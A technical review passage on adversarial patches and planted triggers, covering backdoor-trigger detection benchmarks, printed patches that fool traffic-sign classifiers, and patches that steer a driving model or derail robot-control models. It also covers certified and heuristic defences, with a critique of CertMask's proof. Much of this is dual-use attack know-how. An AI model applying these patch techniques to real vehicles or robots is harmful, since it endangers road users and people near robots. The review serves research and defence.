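Weaker planted triggers can also be harder to detect, though the effect depends on the model and the detector. For one set of language models, the four best TrojAI detectors scored a perfect 1.0 when the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, scores varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. But in an earlier round with question-answering models, most detectors' scores fell by less than 0.05 when the triggers were weaker.

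In the image benchmark, stronger triggers were not reliably easier to find. The style triggers worked 82% to 100% of the time, but nobody could reliably find them. With FEUD, people recognised three of the four object triggers, which were much weaker. The chair was the weakest of the secret triggers, working 17.6% of the time, yet four of the five entries found it. Only three found the potted plant, which worked 40% of the time. A trigger's type and how easily a person can recognise it seem to matter at least as much as its strength.

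Even the weak object triggers are strong compared with natural errors. The network classifies 31% of photographs containing a fork as "cicada", whatever else they show. By contrast, when the classes were unrelated, SNAFUE's photographs almost never worked on as many as half of the source images.

Planted triggers are also easier to find in other ways. The searcher knows the target class and, in the main benchmark, the source class. The target class is random, so a method can safely discard anything that resembles it, whereas natural errors are most common between similar classes. People also choose triggers that other people can recognise. AmbrosM relied on this by assuming that a human had designed the curves and that they would be simple. A network's accidental errors may not have simple causes.

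A high score on planted triggers is thus weak evidence that a method will find natural errors. A low score is more worrying, since a tool that misses a strong, recognisable trigger will probably miss a faint one of the same type. But a method with a low score can still be useful, as SNAFUE found only one secret trigger but had many successes with natural errors.

Researchers could make the test more realistic by planting the same trigger at several strengths and recording the strength at which each method begins to fail. They could also paste each object a method guesses into new photographs and give credit for any that produces the target label. If adding a barrel made the classifier label pictures "drum", the barrel would then count as a discovery, even though nobody had planted it as a trigger.

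## Printing, other models and defences

Most of the success rates so far come from patches pasted into image files. Outside a laboratory, an attacker has to print the patch and get it in front of a camera, often without access to the classifier. The system may also have a defence.

### What changes in front of a camera

When an attacker pastes a patch into a file, the network receives exactly the pixel values that the search produced. Printing changes some of these values because printers can't reproduce every colour, and the camera then distorts the printed colours further. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) penalise colour values outside the range from 32 to 223 (on a scale of 0 to 255), because extreme values are the most likely to print wrongly.

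A patch photographed from three times as far away spans a third as many pixels in each direction, and any detail finer than a pixel averages out. Small changes of angle matter less, because turning a patch by 15° narrows it by only 3%. Turning it by 60° halves its width. Light and movement also matter. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a test that combines these problems, with printed patches on and around parked and moving cars, in sun and shade, photographed from heights of about 40 and 60 metres.

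Attackers usually account for changes in how the patch appears in an image by averaging over them during the search, as Brown and colleagues did with position, size and rotation. At each step, Ji and colleagues test four random versions of the patched sign, rotated by up to 15°, resized by up to 10%, and brightened or darkened by up to 20%. Testing more versions would make the patch more robust, but each one requires another run of the network.

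Other parts of the recognition system can also make a targeted attack fail. A car's vision system has to find the sign in the camera frame and crop it before a classifier can label it. If a patch disrupts detection, the system may miss the sign entirely instead of reporting the one the attacker wanted. Experiments that give the classifier cropped photographs don't test this step.

### Tests on real and printed traffic signs

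According to Ji and colleagues, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) were the first to study how easily traffic-sign classifiers can be attacked. They designed black and white stickers using photographs of a sign from various distances and angles, and simulated changes. When they put the printed stickers on signs, the classifier misread the signs. Researchers still use this method, called RP2.

To make a patch that drivers would not notice, Ji and colleagues used a thin ring around the edge of a traffic sign. The ring covers less than 10% of the image on average and leaves the number or symbol visible. The search lowers the logit of the correct class, so the attack is untargeted.

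The network used in the search misclassified 78.3% of phone photographs of patched signs printed on A4 paper. The photographs were taken from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, both head-on and from 15° to either side. The network recognised all the matching prints without a patch. The attack's best rate on image files was 84.1% for the same network, so printing seems to have reduced the attack's success only slightly. Success fell with distance but hardly changed with the angle.

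These distances are short even after allowing for the prints' small size. A print 20 cm wide at 1.5 metres looks as large as a 60 cm sign at 4.5 metres, and a car has to recognise signs from much further away.

In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (August 2026) reported a test on a real "Speed Limit 35" sign. They used RP2 to design two horizontal bars that covered about 19% of the sign, then photographed it from 76, 203, 292 and 458 cm. Four ordinary networks that RP2 had not used to design the bars read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. Four networks trained with the team's own method read it correctly in 12 of 16.

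The 16 cases come from only four photographs of one sign, so they are weak evidence of how large the benefit is. In the team's much larger digital tests, the same training raised accuracy against RP2 by 2 to 8 percentage points, compared with 37.5 points in the physical test. The team does not report results for photographs of the sign without the bars, or whether the wrong answers matched a chosen target.

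Neither test shows that a printed patch can make a classifier label one road sign as another of the attacker's choice. The DiffSign posters had no real sign to override, and Casper and colleagues photographed their printed patches next to everyday objects, not on road signs.

### Why a chosen error transfers less well

On a new network, a patch loses whatever part of its effect depended on details of the network it was made for.

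Suppose two networks give a whale photograph the same logits. A patch lowers the whale logit by 3 and raises the shark logit by 4 on network A, but has only half as much effect on network B:

| | Whale | Seal | Shark | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either network, no patch | 8 | 7.5 | 5 | whale |
| Network A with patch | 5 | 7.5 | 9 | shark |
| Network B with patch | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7 | seal |

The patch still causes an error on network B, but not the one the attacker wanted. An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class overtakes the correct one, whereas a targeted attack has to raise one particular class above all the others. This example is only an illustration, but it fits the results of Pintor and colleagues, whose patches greatly reduced accuracy on unfamiliar networks but rarely produced the target class.

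Ji and colleagues' printed signs also fooled three other networks, with untargeted success rates of 43.3%, 46.7% and 51.7% on the photographs. The team had chosen patches that transferred especially well. In the digital tests, patches made on a small traffic-sign network called GTSRB-CNN often fooled the other three, but patches made on those three had limited success against it.

### Patches that disrupt or steer robots

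A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to put a cup on a shelf, and outputs movements for a robot. A targeted attack on such a model aims for a particular movement instead of a particular class, and an untargeted attack aims only to make the task fail.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *When Robots Obey the Patch* that most earlier patches against these models worked on only one model. They instead optimised a single patch in a feature space that different models share, and it transferred to other models, tasks and camera angles, and to physical robots. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a black-box attack that places a patterned sphere in the robot's workspace. It uses only the model's outputs to search for patterns that pull the robot off its normal path and make the task fail.

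*Beyond Crash* (2026) reports a targeted attack on a driving model. The researchers programmed a physical vehicle to go straight, then showed it patches for "left", "straight" and "right" on a phone screen. The steering followed whichever patch was shown, and the vehicle completed the sequence in both test environments. To prepare for real conditions, the researchers had varied the patches' brightness, contrast, size and sharpness during the search.

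An unoptimised picture can also greatly reduce a model's success rate. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested a model called π0.5 on simulated household tasks, and it normally completed 54.4% of them. When an optimised patch appeared for ten short intervals per attempt, the success rate fell to 26.0%. An unoptimised picture of a robot gripper reduced it to 4.4%, possibly because the model mistook the picture for its own gripper. The comparison is not quite fair, because the patch was optimised to cause wrong movements rather than failed tasks.

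### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a defence that gives the same benefit as covering the patch, without the defender needing to know where it is. The defence works with any image classifier and needs only an assumed maximum patch size.

The defender first prepares a set of masks such that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask has to be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. The defence then works as follows:

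1. Cover the image with each mask in turn and record the network's label.
2. If all the labels agree, output that label.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Keep it in place and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If the label never changes, output it.
4. If no mask passes this check, output the most common label from step 1.

For example, in a 6 by 6 pixel image, four masks of 4 by 4 pixels, one in each corner, are enough to ensure that at least one mask fully covers a 2 by 2 patch, wherever the patch is. The left masks cover columns 1 to 4 and the right masks cover columns 3 to 6, so any two neighbouring columns fall within one of these ranges. The same holds for the rows.

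Suppose the image shows a whale and the patch is in the top-left corner, where only mask A covers it. The attacker can influence every prediction in which the patch stays visible, and uses this to produce "shark" under two masks and "seal" under a third as a decoy:

| First mask | Label | Adding A | Adding B | Adding C | Adding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | whale | whale | whale | whale | whale |
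| B | seal | whale | seal | seal | seal |
| C | shark | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |
| D | shark | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed |

"Shark" is the most common label, so the defence checks masks A and B. Mask B fails because adding mask A hides the patch and changes the label back to "whale". Mask A passes, so the defence outputs "whale".

The result is guaranteed if the network labels the clean image correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, which makes ten combinations here. Under this condition, the attacker has no way to win:

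- The masks can't all agree on a wrong label, because A gives "whale".
- A wrong label can't pass the second round, because adding A always gives "whale".
- A wrong majority can't decide the result, because "whale" under mask A passes the check first.

The proof holds for any patch content and for an attacker who knows the network and the defence. With the 36 masks that Xiang and colleagues normally use, it requires 666 correct predictions per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which all the required predictions are correct.

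Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 62.1% with a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on ordinary images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% without the defence. Certified accuracy fell as the assumed patch size increased, to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the image and 20.5% for 25%. The defence took about 0.67 seconds per image. A faster setting with fewer, larger masks took 0.08 seconds but reduced certified accuracy to 44.3%.

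Checking the condition requires the clean image and its correct label, so a defender can't determine whether the guarantee applies to an image received in deployment. *MRCert* (2026) provides conditions that a defender can check on an image that may already contain a patch, using up to four masks at once.

### When the mask hides the evidence

PatchCleanser depends on the network recognising an object with parts of it covered, which normally trained networks often fail to do with traffic signs. Using such networks, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic-sign images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A mask at the edge caused about 3% errors in one of the networks, but a mask over the centre caused 50% to 59%, because it hid the digits that distinguish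 a limit of 30 from one of 50 or 80.

They then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% for a small network and 60.0% for a ResNet-50. Against actual patches, the ResNet-50 with the defence classified 85.7% of images correctly, compared with 74.6% after normal training. The normally trained ResNet-50 was slightly more accurate under attack without the defence, at 76.6%.

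The patches in this test were digital, untargeted and optimised against the undefended network. An attacker who took the masks into account might succeed more often, but the certified accuracy already covers such attacks.

### CertMask and its voting rule

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses only one round of masks. It places smaller masks more densely, so that exactly k of them, usually six, completely cover each possible patch. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence outputs that label. Otherwise, it outputs the most common one.

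For a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, CertMask's reported certified accuracy is 75.5% with a vision transformer, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser, and 69.8% with a ResNet, compared with 53.0%. Smaller masks explain much of the gain. At this patch size, CertMask covers 48 by 48 pixels at a time, while PatchCleanser's formula gives masks of 64 by 64. PatchCleanser also requires correct labels under two masks at once.

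CertMask needs more network runs than PatchCleanser for the 2% patch, although Lyu and colleagues also describe it as needing much less computation. Their reason is that the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks and not to its square, but CertMask needs many more masks. Their formula gives 1,176, and the network has to run once for each. PatchCleanser needs 36 runs when the labels agree, as they usually do on clean images, and at most 666 when they don't. Lyu and colleagues report no running times.

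The guarantee has a more serious problem, because the paper's theorems prove that enough masks cover the patch but not that the vote then gives the correct label. Suppose six masks hide the patch and give the correct label, "whale", and a seventh covers enough of it to give "whale" as well. The other 1,169 masks give "shark". No label appears exactly six times, so the rule outputs the most common one, "shark". This failure follows from the published rule, and the attacker need not know about it. Unless the certification includes a further condition, the 75.5% is not a guarantee in PatchCleanser's sense.

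### Filters, concepts and sparse autoencoders

Other defences try to remove whatever makes a patch effective, without a proof that this works. The important test for them is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises the patch to get past it. A defence can do well against standard patches simply because they weren't designed to get past it.

Filtered-ViT, by Khanal and colleagues, smooths the image before classifying it. The filter replaces each pixel with a typical value from its surroundings, using windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels, and gives more weight to similar and nearby pixels. A vision transformer then classifies many partial views of the image and takes a vote. Robust accuracy was 53.2% with one patch covering 1% of the image and 46.3% with four such patches. The same kind of vote without the filter reached 31.2% with four patches.

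A correct label counts towards these figures only if it wins the vote by a margin taken from an earlier certified defence. But the filter runs before the vote and can spread a patch's influence to neighbouring pixels, and the paper does not prove that the margin allows for this. It also reports no tests with patches optimised to survive the filter.

*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's activations to choose which parts of an image to blur. For each class, the method breaks the activations into a few recurring patterns, called concepts, and ranks them by their influence on the prediction. Given a new image, it takes the two most influential concepts for the predicted class and blurs the 5% of pixels where each is most active. The defender doesn't need to know the patch's size.

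On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the method recovered the correct label for 94% to 96% of successfully attacked images, compared with 90% to 92% for PatchCleanser. However, the team ran PatchCleanser with fewer masks than usual. With its normal settings and a different ResNet, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 94.4% on the same ten classes against a 2% patch, compared with the 91.2% measured here.

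Horiba and colleagues' defence for robot-control models also works on activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder on normal runs and looked for a feature that became active whenever a patch appeared. The defence subtracts part of that feature's contribution only when a separate linear classifier detects a patch. Subtracting it all the time reduced π0.5's success rate on tasks without a patch from 54.4% to 35.2%.

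The defence's gains in success rate against the optimised patch were small. The largest was from 26.0% to 32.4%, for π0.5 with ten short appearances of the patch. With 500 attempts per setting, the other three gains, of 1.0 to 2.4 points, could easily be due to chance. When the patch stayed in view throughout, the defence lowered the success rate from 12.4% to 9.0%.

The table shows how far each defence accounts for an attacker who knows about it:

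| Defence | Attackers who know the defence |
|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | The proof covers them, up to the assumed patch size |
| CertMask | The proof covers the position of the masks but not the vote |
| Filtered-ViT | No test reported |
| Concept-based masking | Not tested; the team names this as a limitation |
| Sparse autoencoder | No test reported |
| MohajerAnsari and colleagues' training | Left to future work |

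### What this means for copy/paste attacks

PatchCleanser's proof holds whatever a patch shows, so it covers a baseball or a traffic light as well as an optimised pattern. The main difficulty is size, because the natural patches that SNAFUE pasted covered about 15% of the image. Xiang and colleagues' results for patches covering 8% and 25% of the image suggest a certified accuracy between 20.5% and 46.1% at that size, though for a different network from the one SNAFUE attacked.

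The images most at risk from copy/paste attacks may also be the hardest to certify. These attacks work best when the network already separates the source and target poorly, so a mask alone may change the label. This is an inference from how the two methods work, as no known study has run SNAFUE against a certified defence.

A mask set designed for one patch gives no guarantee against two patches in different places. Xiang and colleagues tested an extended version on 500 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy was 68.2% for one patch covering 1% of the image and 45.8% for two such patches, because the network then had to recognise the image under four masks. The guarantee also does not cover patches larger than the assumed size or changes to the whole picture, such as a red tint or the crowded scenes generated to fool CLIP.

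Defences that look for signs of an optimised patch could miss an ordinary photograph used as a patch, since it may have none of those signs. Horiba and colleagues' detector, trained on optimised patches, found all of those patches and all patches of random noise, but only 5.7% of plain white patches and 2.2% of black ones. They did not test it on photographs, so the claim that it would miss a photograph of a baseball is only an inference.

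A detector can learn to recognise a particular natural object. After Horiba and colleagues trained one on the gripper picture, their defence raised the success rate under that attack from 4.4% to 33.6%. But the defender had to know the picture in advance, and a copy/paste attacker can choose from hundreds of thousands.

Filtering has been tested once on a real object, a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. An ordinary vision transformer mistook the pacemaker for a lung mass in 74% of trials, compared with 36% for Filtered-ViT. The filter removes fine texture, but a smooth, solid object has little of it.

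Concept-based masking could in principle work better, because it hides whatever most supports the predicted class, whether that is a natural object or an adversarial patch. If a baseball makes the network output "great white shark" by activating a feature for shark teeth, the method might blur the baseball, or it might blur the whale's body instead if that supports "shark" too. Running the defence on the whale photographs with and without the baseball would show which it blurs, but Mehrotra and colleagues tested only adversarial patches.
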